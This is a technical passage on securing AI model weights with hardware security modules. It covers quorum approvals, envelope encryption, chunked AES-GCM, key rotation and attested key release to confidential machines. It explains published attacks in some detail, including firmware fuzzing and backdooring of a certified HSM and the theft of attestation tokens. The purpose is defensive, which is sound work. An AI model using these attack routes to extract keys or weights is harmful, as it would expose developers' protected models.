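Finally, the proof covers only the secrecy of keys, and an intruder in an application's account can still use them. Focardi and Luccio argue that keeping the key inside the module is valuable even so. Their example is an authority that issues website certificates. After a break-in, it can revoke the false certificates and keep its root key, but a developer cannot revoke stolen weights.

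### Testing a configuration by machine

Whether an attack works depends on which keys a customer has and what each key is allowed to do. Some known attacks combine six commands on three different keys, so checking by hand is unreliable. In 2010 Bortolozzo and colleagues built a tool that queried a PKCS#11 device, modeled its behavior and searched for attacks. It extracted sensitive keys from real devices and later became a commercial product.

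In *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs*, Biehl and Künnemann (2024) extended the approach to other interfaces. They used ProVerif, another automated prover, on models of PKCS#11, the YubiHSM 2 (a small module made by Yubico) and web browsers' built-in cryptography functions. When the prover found an attack, their software turned it into a demonstration for that configuration. The search usually took seconds and never more than five minutes, and the demonstrations worked in all their experiments. Running the demonstrations also guards against false alarms, since ProVerif sometimes reports attacks that are impossible in practice.

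An attacker could use the same method, so a developer should not count on an unusual configuration to hide a flaw. The developer can run such a search first, on a test module with the same settings and dummy keys, and repeat it whenever someone adds a key or changes a permission.

### When a quorum helps

A login quorum does not protect against these attacks. Once three people have activated a Luna role or unlocked an nShield card set, an intruder in the application's session can send any command that the session allows. Whether the key can leave the module then depends on its attributes.

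Requiring a quorum for each wrapping operation and attribute change is much more useful. If the wrapping key on CloudHSM has a management quorum of three, an intruder needs three approvals to export it under their own key or change its permissions, even if it is extractable. But CloudHSM's tokens seem to authorize a type of operation rather than a specific one, so three people who think they are approving the routine unwrapping of a data key might approve the export of the wrapping key. If "extractable" were off, the module would reject that export even with all three signatures.

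However, the quorum may not cover the decision to trust a key. AWS does not list marking a key as trusted among the administrator operations that can require a quorum. On nShield, the tool cksotool creates the security officer and manages the role's PIN. The role uses a softcard, so its quorum is one, no matter how many operator cards the developer has issued. One person with that PIN could mark an unsafe key as trusted. An intruder could not gain the same power by deleting the role and creating a new one, because existing keys cannot be wrapped with keys that the new officer marks as trusted.

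The developer should have the module generate the wrapping key as non-extractable, rather than rely only on "wrap with trusted" or approvals to keep it inside. If the module's firmware enforces that rule correctly, neither a careless security officer nor three deceived approvers can have the key wrapped for export through PKCS#11.

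## Can the key be taken out of the module itself?

Keys have been taken out of at least one certified model. In 2019, researchers at Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets, extracted every key from a hardware security module with only control of the host and no password. The vendor fixed the flaws, and researchers who attacked nShield appliances in 2025 did not reach the keys. But no vendor can rule out another such flaw, so a developer should ask whether the quorum would still protect the wrapping key if the module's firmware failed.

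### The Ledger attack of 2019

Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) assumes an intruder who controls the host and can send requests to the module but has no credentials. The researchers first studied the module from the inside, using a feature that lets customers run their own programs on it. They found that its main program ran with full privileges on a version of Linux from 2009. They then sent the module large numbers of randomly altered PKCS#11 requests of the kind it processes before login. They found about 14 memory-handling errors in the firmware, one of which let them run their own code inside the module.

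They then changed the login check so they could log in as administrator without a valid password, and copied the module's entire storage. The module encrypted all its sensitive keys under a single key kept in one of its own components. The researchers' code could read that key, so they could decrypt everything else on another computer. Another flaw, in the firmware signature check, let them install a backdoor that survived later updates. They could also alter the random number generator so that every key the module created afterwards was predictable.

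Ledger did not name the vendor. Gemalto confirmed in June 2019 that the module was its SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2, according to *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions. Gemalto released a patch, but CERT-EU warned that modules with such backdoors could plausibly be in use in critical infrastructure, because an update does not remove the backdoors.

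A login quorum would not have stopped this attack, because the researchers rewrote the login check and the key that protected the storage did not depend on anything a person types or inserts.

Ledger notes that security teams seldom examine these modules, which are expensive and installed in secure locations, so there is almost no independent information about them. A lack of published attacks on an HSM model is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

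Entrust told its customers that nShield was not vulnerable, and Surdhar (2019) gives several reasons in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*. An nShield module loads only signed software, does not go back to older firmware with known flaws, and runs customers' own programs in an isolated environment. Entrust's PKCS#11 library runs on the host, so a memory error in the library endangers a program on the host, not the module.

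One of Entrust's other reasons, that nShield did not include Milenage, is out of date. The vulnerable module had implemented this mobile-phone algorithm with several errors. The *nShield5s HSM Security Target (SCCS certification)*, which sets the scope of a later evaluation of Entrust's current card, lists Milenage among the card's functions, though not among the algorithms that the evaluators endorsed. The newer code may be free of those errors, but the 2019 assurance does not cover it.

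### The nShield advisories of 2025

In August 2025 Entrust published a security advisory about its network appliances, which contain an nShield card, an ordinary computer and a board that manages the chassis. The findings came from research at Google, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-59695*. That December, public vulnerability databases added entries for the nShield Connect XC, 5c and HSMi.

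Most of the flaws require physical access to the appliance. An intruder can open the chassis without leaving evidence, according to *CVE-2025-59703* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. They can then gain debugging access to the management board, a flaw that INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025) rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and make lasting changes to its firmware (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59694*, 2025). With elevated privileges, they can also read and alter the appliance's disk, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59701* (2025) lists as unencrypted. Such an intruder can falsify tamper events, according to *CVE-2025-59702* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), so the developer cannot rely on the appliance's own record of tampering.

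Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* reports that the testers got into the appliance through a USB port on the front panel but did not access the card inside or its keys. Entrust knew of no attacks on customers, released a software update that blocks this use of the port, and now ships new appliances with the update installed. The database lists versions 13.6.12 and 13.9.0 as the first without the flaws. The update does not make a tamper label harder to peel off, so the developer still has to control who can get near the appliance.

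Entrust also says that nobody can exploit the issue remotely. That applies to the attack through the front panel. But the flaw listed on releasealert.dev requires administrator rights on the appliance's operating system, and its description does not mention physical access.

An intruder in the appliance is probably in much the same position as an intruder on the host, and the quorum still protects a locked key. But if three holders later insert their cards at the altered appliance, they unlock the key for the intruder too.

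### When a quorum survives a broken module

The outcome of an attack on the module depends on the type of quorum and on whether the wrapping key is loaded at the time:

| What happens | Module that combines shares | Module that counts approvals |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker runs code in the module while the key is loaded | Key exposed | Key exposed |
| An attacker runs code in the module while the key is locked | Key safe until the cards next unlock it | Key exposed |
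| A thief takes the module but no cards or signing keys | Key safe | Key safe only if the casing and firmware hold |

The entries for combining shares apply to an nShield key protected by an operator card set. A key protected directly by the module key has no card set.

The second row is less reassuring if the attacker can leave a backdoor, as Ledger's researchers did. The altered firmware could copy the token the next time three cards are inserted. Cardholders who suspect a break-in should not insert their cards into that module, even after an update. The developer should move the Security World to a new module and investigate the old one.

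A replacement module needs checking too. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the scripts that the Calyx Institute, an American nonprofit, uses to set up its modules. The most serious finding in its report, *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026), was that the checks after a factory reset could not rule out rogue administrator keys. Someone who plants such a key before the ceremony might not need the quorum that the ceremony creates.

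It is hard to establish from outside how well a casing resists a determined thief. The CalyxOS project (2026), which makes the Calyx Institute's version of Android, accepts that a national intelligence service might extract keys from a module in its possession, but still considers modules much more secure than key files on a computer. If the developer expects such an opponent, combining shares is safer than counting approvals.

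### A key that anyone could guess

No quorum helps if the wrapping key is predictable. In October 2026, eight root certificates of eMudhra, an Indian company that issues website certificates, were found to have private keys with one unpredictable byte instead of 48, so an attacker had to try only 256 possibilities for each key. According to OpenNET's *Проблемные корневые сертификаты eMudhra были сгенерированы в HSM и прошли независимый аудит* (2026), eMudhra says it generated the keys at a public ceremony in April 2025, on modules certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. It says a fault while wrapping and unwrapping keys produced a second, weak set, which the certificates used. The certificates then passed an independent audit. The company did not yet know what had caused the fault.

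According to eMudhra, nobody noticed the weakness because the private keys never left the modules in plaintext. A weak wrapping key for model weights would go unnoticed for the same reason. A thief with the wrapped data key and the encrypted weights could try all 256 possible wrapping keys on a laptop, without the module or any cards.

A wrapping key that the module generates as non-extractable never goes through the step that eMudhra blames. The developer can also test for the most obvious failures by wrapping a known dummy key, then trying to unwrap it elsewhere with keys that are nearly all zeros. If one of them works, the wrapping key offers no protection. Passing the test does not prove that the key is random, because a faulty generator could produce predictable keys that look random.

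### Flaws in cards and approval keys

The chips in smartcards and approvers' security keys can also leak secrets. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, describes a side-channel flaw found in Infineon chips in 2024, through which an attacker could learn a secret from physical signals the chip gives off as it works. The flaw affected YubiKeys, small devices that many people use to log in and sign. Nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware, so owners had to replace the device to get a complete fix.

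If the approvers in a counting scheme use a flawed device, a thief could take one, copy its signing key and return it before the owner notices. With a quorum of three, the thief would have to do this three times, but if all the approvers have the same type of device, the same method would work each time. The developer can limit this risk by buying from several manufacturers and making sure that no more than two of the five approvers have the same type.

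If the chips in nShield smartcards leaked their secrets, copied operator cards would still be useless without the module key. Administrator cards lack that protection, so such a flaw could remove the main obstacle to opening the Security World outside a module.

Passphrases are a weak second barrier if only a chip limits the guessing. *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers used physical attacks on security chips in AMD and some Intel computers to get past the limit on wrong PINs, and could find a PIN in days instead of years. Those chips are not nShield cards, but nShield's delay after wrong passphrases is the same kind of limit. A long random passphrase would remain safe even without the delay.

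A weakness in the signature algorithm would be worse for a counting scheme, because an attacker might not need the devices at all. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to new cryptography, after AI companies privately reported discoveries that affect current methods. Officials have not said what those discoveries are. Petersson cites the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's interpretation that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. The security expert Bruce Schneier has said that a reliable source told him P-256, the most common of these curves, was broken. The NSA and the White House cyber office said on December 2 that there was no immediate, widespread threat.

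An attacker who could compute the approvers' private keys from their public keys, which aren't kept secret, could sign every approval alone. Developers should therefore stop using P-256 for approval keys, even before the details are public. The NSA suggests at least RSA-3072 or the larger curve P-384 for the root keys of updated systems.

Shares do not have this weakness, since Shamir's secret sharing is secure against any amount of computing power and an AES wrapping key does not use elliptic curves. But a developer with remote cardholders should ask Entrust which algorithms set up the encrypted channel between card and module.

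This year's news about RSA is less alarming. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, 2026) describes researchers who forged signatures without finding the private key, which would be enough to get past a module that counts signatures. The forgery took 1,380 years of processor time, spread over more than five months, and worked only on 1024-bit keys and signatures without the usual padding (extra formatting added before signing). *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The control keys for Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM have 2048 bits.

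### What certification tests

Gemalto's module had a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate when Ledger broke it. CERT-EU concluded, as NIST also cautions, that certification does not guarantee security. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a blog post, adds that the testing laboratory does not examine the application that calls the module, the people who hold the operator cards or the ceremony that created the keys. Certified products have also contained the Infineon flaw, and the self-tests that FIPS requires caused a flaw in one YubiKey.

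Certified modules also often depend on startup programs and update software that the certificate does not cover, according to a bulk reading of security policies published on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Several modules use U-Boot, a common startup program, and in some it helps to check the firmware's signature. The attack on Gemalto's module shows what can happen when a signature check fails.

Some products also undergo an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a document called the security target lists the claims to be tested. The security target for the nShield 5s covers the card with firmware 13.5.1 and requires at least two administrators to restore from a backup. A developer that sets the administrator quorum to one breaks that rule and cannot rely on the evaluation.

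### Patches and certificates

A certificate applies to exact firmware versions, so fixing a flaw can take a module out of its certified state. The developer must then choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and corrected firmware that no laboratory has finished testing. For model weights, the corrected version is usually better unless a contract or law requires the certificate.

Certificates also lapse without any change to the device. AWS said the certificate for its older CloudHSM type, hsm1.medium, would move to the historical list on January 4, 2026. Customers who needed a current certificate had to migrate to the newer type, hsm2m.medium. According to the 808bits post, a sales engineer at a large vendor said that over 90% of customers who buy certified modules turn off FIPS mode, the certified configuration.

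Developers should expect to patch more often. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), AI models at the two companies independently found a critical flaw that had gone unnoticed for 18 years in the firmware that starts ordinary computers. Attackers can use similar tools on module firmware if they can get a copy. Every nShield firmware upgrade needs the administrator cards, so developers should make sure enough administrators can meet within days of a security advisory.

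### Why some operators use two vendors

Ledger assumes that security can differ greatly between vendors, and even between one vendor's models. Entrust's reply to the 2019 attack suggests that a flaw in one vendor's module may not exist in another's. Some operators therefore buy modules from two vendors, but this can make theft harder or easier.

A developer with modules from two vendors can wrap the data key separately under a wrapping key in each. If one vendor's product fails, the other can still unwrap the data key, but a thief needs to break only one of them. Alternatively, the developer can wrap the data key under the first vendor's key, then encrypt the result under the second vendor's key. A thief must then break both modules, but if either one fails, the developer can't unwrap the data key.

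Suppose that each vendor's module has a 5% chance of an exploitable flaw over some period and a 1% chance of being unavailable when needed, and that these events are independent:

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can get the data key | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 5% | 1% |
| A separate copy under each vendor's key | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| Two layers, one for each vendor | 0.25% | 2% |

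Two layers suit unreleased models, which a developer rarely unlocks and can usually wait a day for. They also allow two separate groups of cardholders, so a thief who corrupts one quorum still has to corrupt the other. For a model in service, a second copy may be worth the extra risk, since an outage would interrupt every customer.

The 0.25% is optimistic if the two products share parts. Two vendors may buy the same chip, use the same boot program or rely on the same elliptic curve. Before paying for a second vendor, the developer should ask both which chip models and software components their modules use.

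## Why can the module not decrypt the weights itself?

A module can decrypt weights, but decrypting a large model would take it hours or days, and it would then have to return the weights to the host unencrypted. Developers therefore use the module only to unwrap the short data key and decrypt the weights on an ordinary processor.

### How long 2 TB takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. In the data sheet for its Connect XC appliances, Entrust lists a rate of 9,700 KB per second for AES-256 encryption of 1,024-byte messages on the fastest appliance. If decryption is equally fast, that appliance would take about 57 hours to decrypt 2 TB, and the slowest, at 795 KB per second, would take 29 days.

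Entrust stopped selling these appliances in October 2025 and will maintain them until the end of 2027, according to its *nShield Solo XC and nShield Connect XC HSMs are sunsetting*. For the current nShield 5c, Entrust publishes rates for signing and key generation but not for bulk encryption. The network ports still limit how fast data can reach the module. Sending 2 TB through one port takes 4.4 hours on the standard 5c, which has gigabit ports, and 27 minutes on a version with 10-gigabit ports. Customers can combine ports, but the card inside may be slower than the network.

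The module processes more data per second when messages are larger, because each request takes a roughly fixed amount of work. IBM (2020) measured this on the Crypto Express7S, a module for its mainframes. With eight programs sending requests at once, the module encrypted about 27,000 messages per second when each was 64 bytes, and almost as many when each was 1,024 bytes. With 1 MiB messages it reached 208 MB per second, nearly eight times its data rate with 1,024-byte messages. A similar gain on the Connect XC would shorten the 57 hours to about seven.

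Other vendors' figures are harder to use. Thales lists 17,000 AES-GCM transactions per second for its fastest Luna S model, and Tom's Hardware's *Marvell Unveils LiquidSecurity 2 HSM* reports up to a million per second for Marvell's card. Neither source gives a message size. If each message were 1,024 bytes, Luna would need 32 hours to process 2 TB and Marvell's card 33 minutes. Converge Digest reported bulk encryption at 10 Gbit/s for the first LiquidSecurity modules, then made by Cavium. AWS publishes only signing rates for CloudHSM and advises customers to run their own load tests.

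Ordinary server processors are much faster than the module because they have built-in instructions for AES. A single core reaches about 13.9 GB per second with AES-256-GCM, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, from BoringSSL, Google's version of the OpenSSL encryption library, reports similar rates on several processors.

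| Device | Rate | Time for 2 TB | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| nShield Connect XC High, 1,024-byte messages | 9.7 MB/s | 57 hours | Entrust |
| IBM Crypto Express7S, 1,024-byte messages | 26.5 MB/s | 21 hours | IBM |
| IBM Crypto Express7S, 1 MiB messages | 208 MB/s | 2.7 hours | IBM |
| nShield 5c, limit of one gigabit port | 125 MB/s | 4.4 hours | Entrust |
| nShield 5c 10G, limit of one port | 1.25 GB/s | 27 minutes | Entrust |
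| AMD Genoa server processor, 16 KB messages | 10.1 GB/s | 3.3 minutes | BoringSSL |
| Intel Emerald Rapids server processor, 16 KB messages | 14.2 GB/s | 2.3 minutes | BoringSSL |

It would take about 1,400 of the fastest Connect XC appliances to match one processor core. A running program can encrypt data with almost no loss of speed. AMD's *Accelerating Applications with AOCL Cryptography* (2026) reports that when a database encrypted everything it wrote to storage, sequential writes were within 2% of the speed without encryption, though the AES mode in this test did not detect tampering.

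### Why a faster module would not protect the model

An IBM z15 mainframe holds up to 16 of the modules in the table, which together would encrypt 2 TB in ten minutes at full speed. But the decrypted weights would still go to the host. AWS says its CloudHSM modules return results over an encrypted channel to client software, which passes them to the application. The channel protects the weights from eavesdroppers on the network, but an intruder who controls the host can copy them from its memory as soon as they arrive. The intruder then no longer needs the data key, because a model runs without one.

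Running the model inside the module would avoid this, and Entrust sells an option, CodeSafe, for running customers' own programs there. But modules have far too little memory for a large model. Luna S modules have at most 64 MB, and the weights in this example are about 31,000 times that size.

Decrypting in the module would have one advantage. An intruder who has already copied the encrypted files can take a data key out on a slip of paper or in a web request. If the key stayed in the module, they would have to move 2 TB of decrypted weights out of the host, which takes at least 4.4 hours over a gigabit connection. A developer that monitors outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing the transfer.

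IBM's mainframes offer this advantage at close to full speed. The module decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it under a key that belongs to the mainframe's processor. The processor's AES circuits can use the result, which IBM calls a protected key, without the data key ever appearing unencrypted in memory that the operating system can address. In IBM's tests, one processor decrypted about 11.9 GB per second this way, or 2 TB in under three minutes. The decrypted weights still end up in ordinary memory, so an intruder can steal the model but not the key.

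### Envelope encryption for a weights file

For model weights, envelope encryption could look like this:

1. A program on a well-guarded server generates a random 256-bit data key.
2. The program divides the weights into chunks and encrypts each one with AES-256-GCM, which also produces a 16-byte authentication tag for every chunk. The tag shows whether anyone has changed the chunk.
3. The program sends the data key to the module, which wraps it under the wrapping key.
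4. The program stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights, notes which wrapping key it used, and erases the plaintext data key.
5. Later, a server that needs the model sends the wrapped data key to the module. With the quorum's approval, the module unwraps it once. The server then decrypts all the chunks and checks each tag before it uses the data.

The module handles only a few dozen bytes in steps 3 and 5, however large the model is. If it decrypted the weights itself, and 200 servers restarted together after a power failure and each loaded the whole model, it would have to process 400 TB, which would take 3.7 days at 10 Gbit/s. IBM's module unwraps at least 3,222 AES keys per second, so it could unwrap 200 data keys in less than a tenth of a second. The drawback is that the data key leaves the module in step 5, usually for the server's memory.

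Step 3 can be a nuisance during training, when a developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few hours. With an AES wrapping key, someone has to gather three cardholders for every new data key or keep the wrapping key loaded. Reusing one data key for all checkpoints would avoid gathering the cardholders each time, but a leak of that key would expose every checkpoint.

Another solution is an RSA wrapping key. The training servers encrypt each new data key with the public half, without the module or the cards, and only unwrapping needs the private half inside the module. Anyone with the public half can also make a validly wrapped data key, so the developer should sign the checkpoint files to show where they came from. The RSA key should have at least 3,072 bits, the NSA's minimum for root keys, because an attacker who copies wrapped data keys today could unwrap them if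 they break the RSA key years from now.

### Why the weights need chunks

AES-GCM cannot encrypt 2 TB as one message. It uses AES to turn the key, a number called a nonce and a block counter into 16 random-looking bytes. It then XORs these with 16 bytes of data, flipping each data bit where the random-looking bit is 1. The counter advances with each block, and no block depends on the one before it, so a processor can work on many at once, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains.

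The 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values, so with 16-byte blocks a message can be just under 64 GiB long. The 2 TB of weights are 29.1 times that limit, so they need at least 30 chunks.

A program that ignored the limit would reuse counter values and produce the same random-looking bytes a second time. XORing two blocks encrypted with the same bytes cancels those bytes and leaves the XOR of the two original blocks. Anyone who knows or can guess one original block, for example because it is part of a standard file header, can then calculate the other.

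The same thing happens if two chunks share a nonce under one data key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that even a single repetition could let attackers infer a secret key. This is the key that protects the tags, not the data key, but an attacker who had it could alter the weights and forge matching tags. Using each chunk's number as its nonce prevents repeats within a file. The program must then use a new data key for each changed version of the file, because the numbering starts again.

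In practice, chunks should be much smaller than 64 GiB. A server should not use any part of a chunk until it has checked the tag, which requires processing the whole chunk, so it would have to hold 64 GiB of unchecked data in memory. Splitting the 2 TB file into 1 MiB chunks gives about 1.9 million chunks, and their tags add only 31 MB. Small chunks also let many cores work in parallel, and a server can fetch a damaged chunk again without the rest. Chunks of 1 MiB hardly slow the processor, since BoringSSL on Emerald Rapids already reached 12.2 GB per second with 4 KB messages, though only 0.39 GB per second with 16-byte ones.

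The tags matter because an attacker who can write to the storage might prefer to change the model rather than steal it. Without tags, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted weights, so someone who knows the file's layout could reverse the sign of a chosen weight without the key.

A tag protects only its own chunk, so someone could still delete the last thousand chunks, or replace a chunk with one from an older version of the model encrypted under the same data key. To prevent this, the program can include the model's name and version, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks in what GCM calls associated data. The program doesn't encrypt this information, but the tag covers it, so a chunk from another file or position fails the check.

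### One data key or hundreds

Developers usually split a large model into many files, called shards. Suppose the 2 TB consists of 400 shards of 5 GB each. The developer can encrypt all of them under one data key or give each shard its own key. The developer can also give each shard its own key, collect the 400 keys in a small file and encrypt that file under a single model key, which the module wraps.

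| Arrangement | Module calls to load the model | Signatures, if each unwrapping needs three | What a leaked key exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data key for all shards | 1 | 3 | All 2 TB |
| One data key per shard | 400 | 1,200 | One 5 GB shard |
| One data key per shard, all under a model key | 1 | 3 | One shard, or all 2 TB if the model key leaks |

The quorum rules can decide whether to use one data key or 400. Once three people have unlocked a wrapping key on an nShield module, the module can unwrap either number without needing the cards again. If a CloudHSM approval covers only one unwrapping, 400 separate keys would require 1,200 signatures every time a server loads the model, and no approver would check them all. Speed matters little here, since IBM's module, at 3,222 keys per second, would unwrap 400 data keys in about an eighth of a second.

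Separate keys limit a leak only if no single machine has all of them. If one server loads the entire model, an intruder there finds 400 keys in memory instead of one and can decrypt just as much. If the model is spread over eight servers, each needs only 50 keys, and an intruder in one of them can decrypt 250 GB. An eighth of a model will not run alone, although the intruder may learn something from it. The developer must also prevent each server from requesting the other servers' keys. A small, closely guarded service would do that by unwrapping the model key and giving each server only its own 50 keys.

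Giving each shard its own key also makes nonces easier to manage, because a program can safely number each shard's chunks from zero. If 400 programs encrypt the shards in parallel under one data key and each numbers its chunks from zero, they use the same nonces, with the consequences described above. A developer that prefers a single key can put the shard's number in the first 4 bytes of the 12-byte nonce and the chunk's number in the other 8.

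For a model that one server loads in full, a single data key is simpler and about as safe. Different models should never share a data key, because the servers running a released model would then have the key to an unreleased one.

### Rotating the wrapping key

Developers replace wrapping keys from time to time. This is called rotation, and it limits how many data keys a future theft of one wrapping key would expose. The module has to rewrap the data keys, but the encrypted weights stay as they are. Customers need a program that goes through all the data keys, and AWS tells those without one to create it.

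Suppose a developer has 1,000 stored model versions, each with 400 separately wrapped data keys. IBM's module unwraps up to 4,601 AES keys per second and wraps up to 8,449, so it could unwrap and rewrap all 400,000 in a little over two minutes. Replacing the data keys as well would mean decrypting 2 PB of weights and encrypting them again, which would take one processor core about 80 hours. Many cores can share that work, but the developer also has to read 2 PB from storage and write it back.

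Getting the quorum's approval may take longer than the cryptography. On an nShield module, three people can unlock both wrapping keys in one visit if the same card set protects them. If each CloudHSM approval covers only one operation, 1,000 data keys need 1,000 unwrappings and 1,000 wrappings, or 6,000 signatures at three per operation. Wrapping only one key per model reduces that number, but a large archive would still need too many approvals to check carefully.

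The program should unwrap each data key inside the module rather than decrypt it, so that no data key reaches the host during the rotation. The temporary copy in the module must be extractable so that the module can wrap it again, so the program should mark it "wrap with trusted".

Some events require more than rotation:

| Event | New wrapping key and rewrapping | New data keys and re-encrypted weights |
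|---|---|---|
| Scheduled rotation | Yes | No |
| A cardholder leaves without returning the card | Advisable | No, unless a quorum of the old cards may be in hostile hands |
| The wrapping key may have leaked | Yes | Yes, for every data key it ever wrapped |
| One data key may have leaked | No | Yes, for the weights under that key |

Rotation is complete only when the old wrapping key can no longer be used. On nShield, the old key remains in encrypted files on the hosts and their backups, and the old cards still open it. Since the data keys have not changed, someone with three old cards, a module of the Security World, and a backup from before the rotation could decrypt today's weights. The developer therefore has to destroy every copy of the old key file or, if recovery is off, the old cards.

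Destroying the old wrapping key too early can also make weights unrecoverable. If the program missed an archived model, nobody can unwrap that model's data key once the old key is gone. Before destroying the old key, the developer should list every wrapped data key, including those on offline tapes, then unwrap each model's data key with the new wrapping key and use it to decrypt at least one chunk of the weights.

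## Where does the data key go once it leaves the module?

The data key goes to the machine that decrypts the weights, and from then on it is only as safe as that machine. On an ordinary server, any administrator can read it. A confidential virtual machine hides it from the physical server's administrator, and an IBM mainframe can use it without exposing it to the operating system. A draft security standard for AI laboratories would go further by allowing only the AI accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that runs the model) to decrypt the weights.

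### An ordinary server

With envelope encryption, the module returns the plaintext data key to the server, which decrypts the weights in host memory and copies them to the accelerators.

Cloud key services work the same way by default. AWS documents that KMS, its key management service, returns plaintext in response to a standard decryption request. When a customer asks for a new data key, KMS returns both a wrapped copy and a plaintext copy.

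Once the data key is in the server's memory, anyone who can read that memory can copy it, even if every cardholder was honest. The program that decrypts the weights can shorten the exposure to a few minutes by erasing the key as soon as it finishes.

A program that overwrites only its own 32-byte copy of the data key may leave another complete copy in the encryption library's memory. AES works with an expanded version of the key, which for a 256-bit key is 240 bytes long and begins with the key itself. Erasing the key protects only against an intruder who arrives later, since someone already watching the memory needs to see the key just once.

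The worst variant is to save the plaintext data key in a file so that the server can restart unattended. Anyone who copies the disk or a backup of it then has both the key and the encrypted weights.

### A confidential virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine runs on a processor that encrypts the machine's memory, so the administrator of the physical server sees only ciphertext. Before releasing the data key, the key service uses attestation to verify that the recipient is such a machine. The hardware signs a statement identifying the device and the software it is running, usually with a hash of the software, called a measurement. The statement also contains a public key whose private half exists only inside the virtual machine. The key service checks the statement, encrypts the data key under that public key, and sends back the result, which the host can relay but cannot read.

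AWS KMS can encrypt a data key under a public key supplied by a Nitro Enclave, which is an isolated virtual machine on a customer's rented server, or by a whole rented server that has a NitroTPM, a virtual security chip. The application sends the public key in a signed attestation document with its request, and KMS verifies where the document came from before encrypting the data key.

Attestation is optional here, so a program with ordinary permission to decrypt can leave out the attestation document and still receive the data key from KMS in plaintext. The developer therefore has to add conditions to the key's policy that reject requests without the document. AWS publishes an example policy that lets an enclave use the key only if its measurements match the listed values. Anyone who can edit the policy can remove these conditions.

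### Azure releases the key itself

Azure's version, called secure key release, works differently in one important way: the key in the vault leaves the module. Microsoft describes the procedure for virtual machines that use SEV-SNP, the memory encryption in AMD's server processors:

1. The customer creates a key in a module, marks it as exportable and attaches a release policy.
2. The customer gives the virtual machine an identity that has permission only to release keys.
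3. A program in the virtual machine gets a report from the processor and sends it to Microsoft's attestation service, which checks it and returns a signed token.
4. The program sends the token to the key vault.
5. The vault compares the token with the release policy. If they match, it encrypts the key under a public key listed in the token and returns it.

Microsoft's example creates an RSA or elliptic-curve key. A developer who follows it for model weights would probably release an RSA wrapping key. The virtual machine could then unwrap the data key, and every other data key under the same wrapping key, without another request to the module. This conflicts with the rule that a wrapping key should be non-extractable. The developer can limit the damage by creating a separate exportable key for each model in service and keeping the archive under a wrapping key that never leaves the module.

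The example's release policy is also too weak to protect model weights. It requires a token from a particular Microsoft attestation service showing that the machine is an AMD-based confidential virtual machine that Azure considers compliant. An intruder could rent such a machine. If they also stole the access token of the developer's virtual machine, they could probably get the key released to their own.

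A stricter policy can require exact values for other items in the attestation token, such as the launch measurement, the machine's identification number, and whether secure boot is on. The policy can only test for equality, so the developer has to edit it whenever a listed value changes. The policy in Microsoft's example is not marked immutable, which suggests someone with sufficient rights over the key could also loosen it.

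The attestation token is valid for eight hours. If it is issued at 9:00 and an intruder takes over the virtual machine at 10:00, the token still describes a healthy machine, and the intruder can use it to request the key until 17:00. Stealing the token without taking over the machine is less useful, because the vault encrypts the key for the machine that the token describes.

### What attestation leaves exposed

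NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design for running a developer's model on someone else's servers. A program in a virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to a key broker. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with known good values and can have NVIDIA or Intel check their own hardware. If everything matches, the broker fetches the model's key from a key management service and delivers it to the virtual machine.

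The evidence has to cover the GPU because the weights end up there. If the broker checked only the processor, it might release the key to a virtual machine with an ordinary GPU, whose memory the host's administrator may be able to read.

In the last step, a program inside the virtual machine hands the plaintext key to the software that runs the model. The data key is therefore in memory again, just as on an ordinary server, but fewer people can reach it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what the design should stop, including a host administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory and a thief who takes unencrypted weights from a disk. It also lists what the design does not stop:

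- malicious software that the model's owner put into the virtual machine;
- flaws in the program that runs the model;
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key release service;
- side channels and physical attacks.

The key release administrator's role most needs a quorum, because this person decides which measurements count as good. If they add the measurement of a program that prints the data key, the broker will release the key to that program, and every signature will be genuine.

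### Approving software instead of restarts

The quorum can control this list of measurements. Three people approve each new version of the software, and servers that run an approved version get the data key automatically. A fleet of 200 servers that each restart once a month needs 2,400 key releases a year, but if the developer updates the software weekly, the approvers meet only 52 times and have time to examine each version. This solves much of the problem of unattended restarts, and an intruder who takes over the host gains nothing by restarting the server.

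A measurement looks like a random number, so the approvers have to know which software it stands for. NVIDIA mentions source review, outside audits and reproducible builds for sensitive deployments. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, so each approver can calculate the measurement on their own computer and compare.

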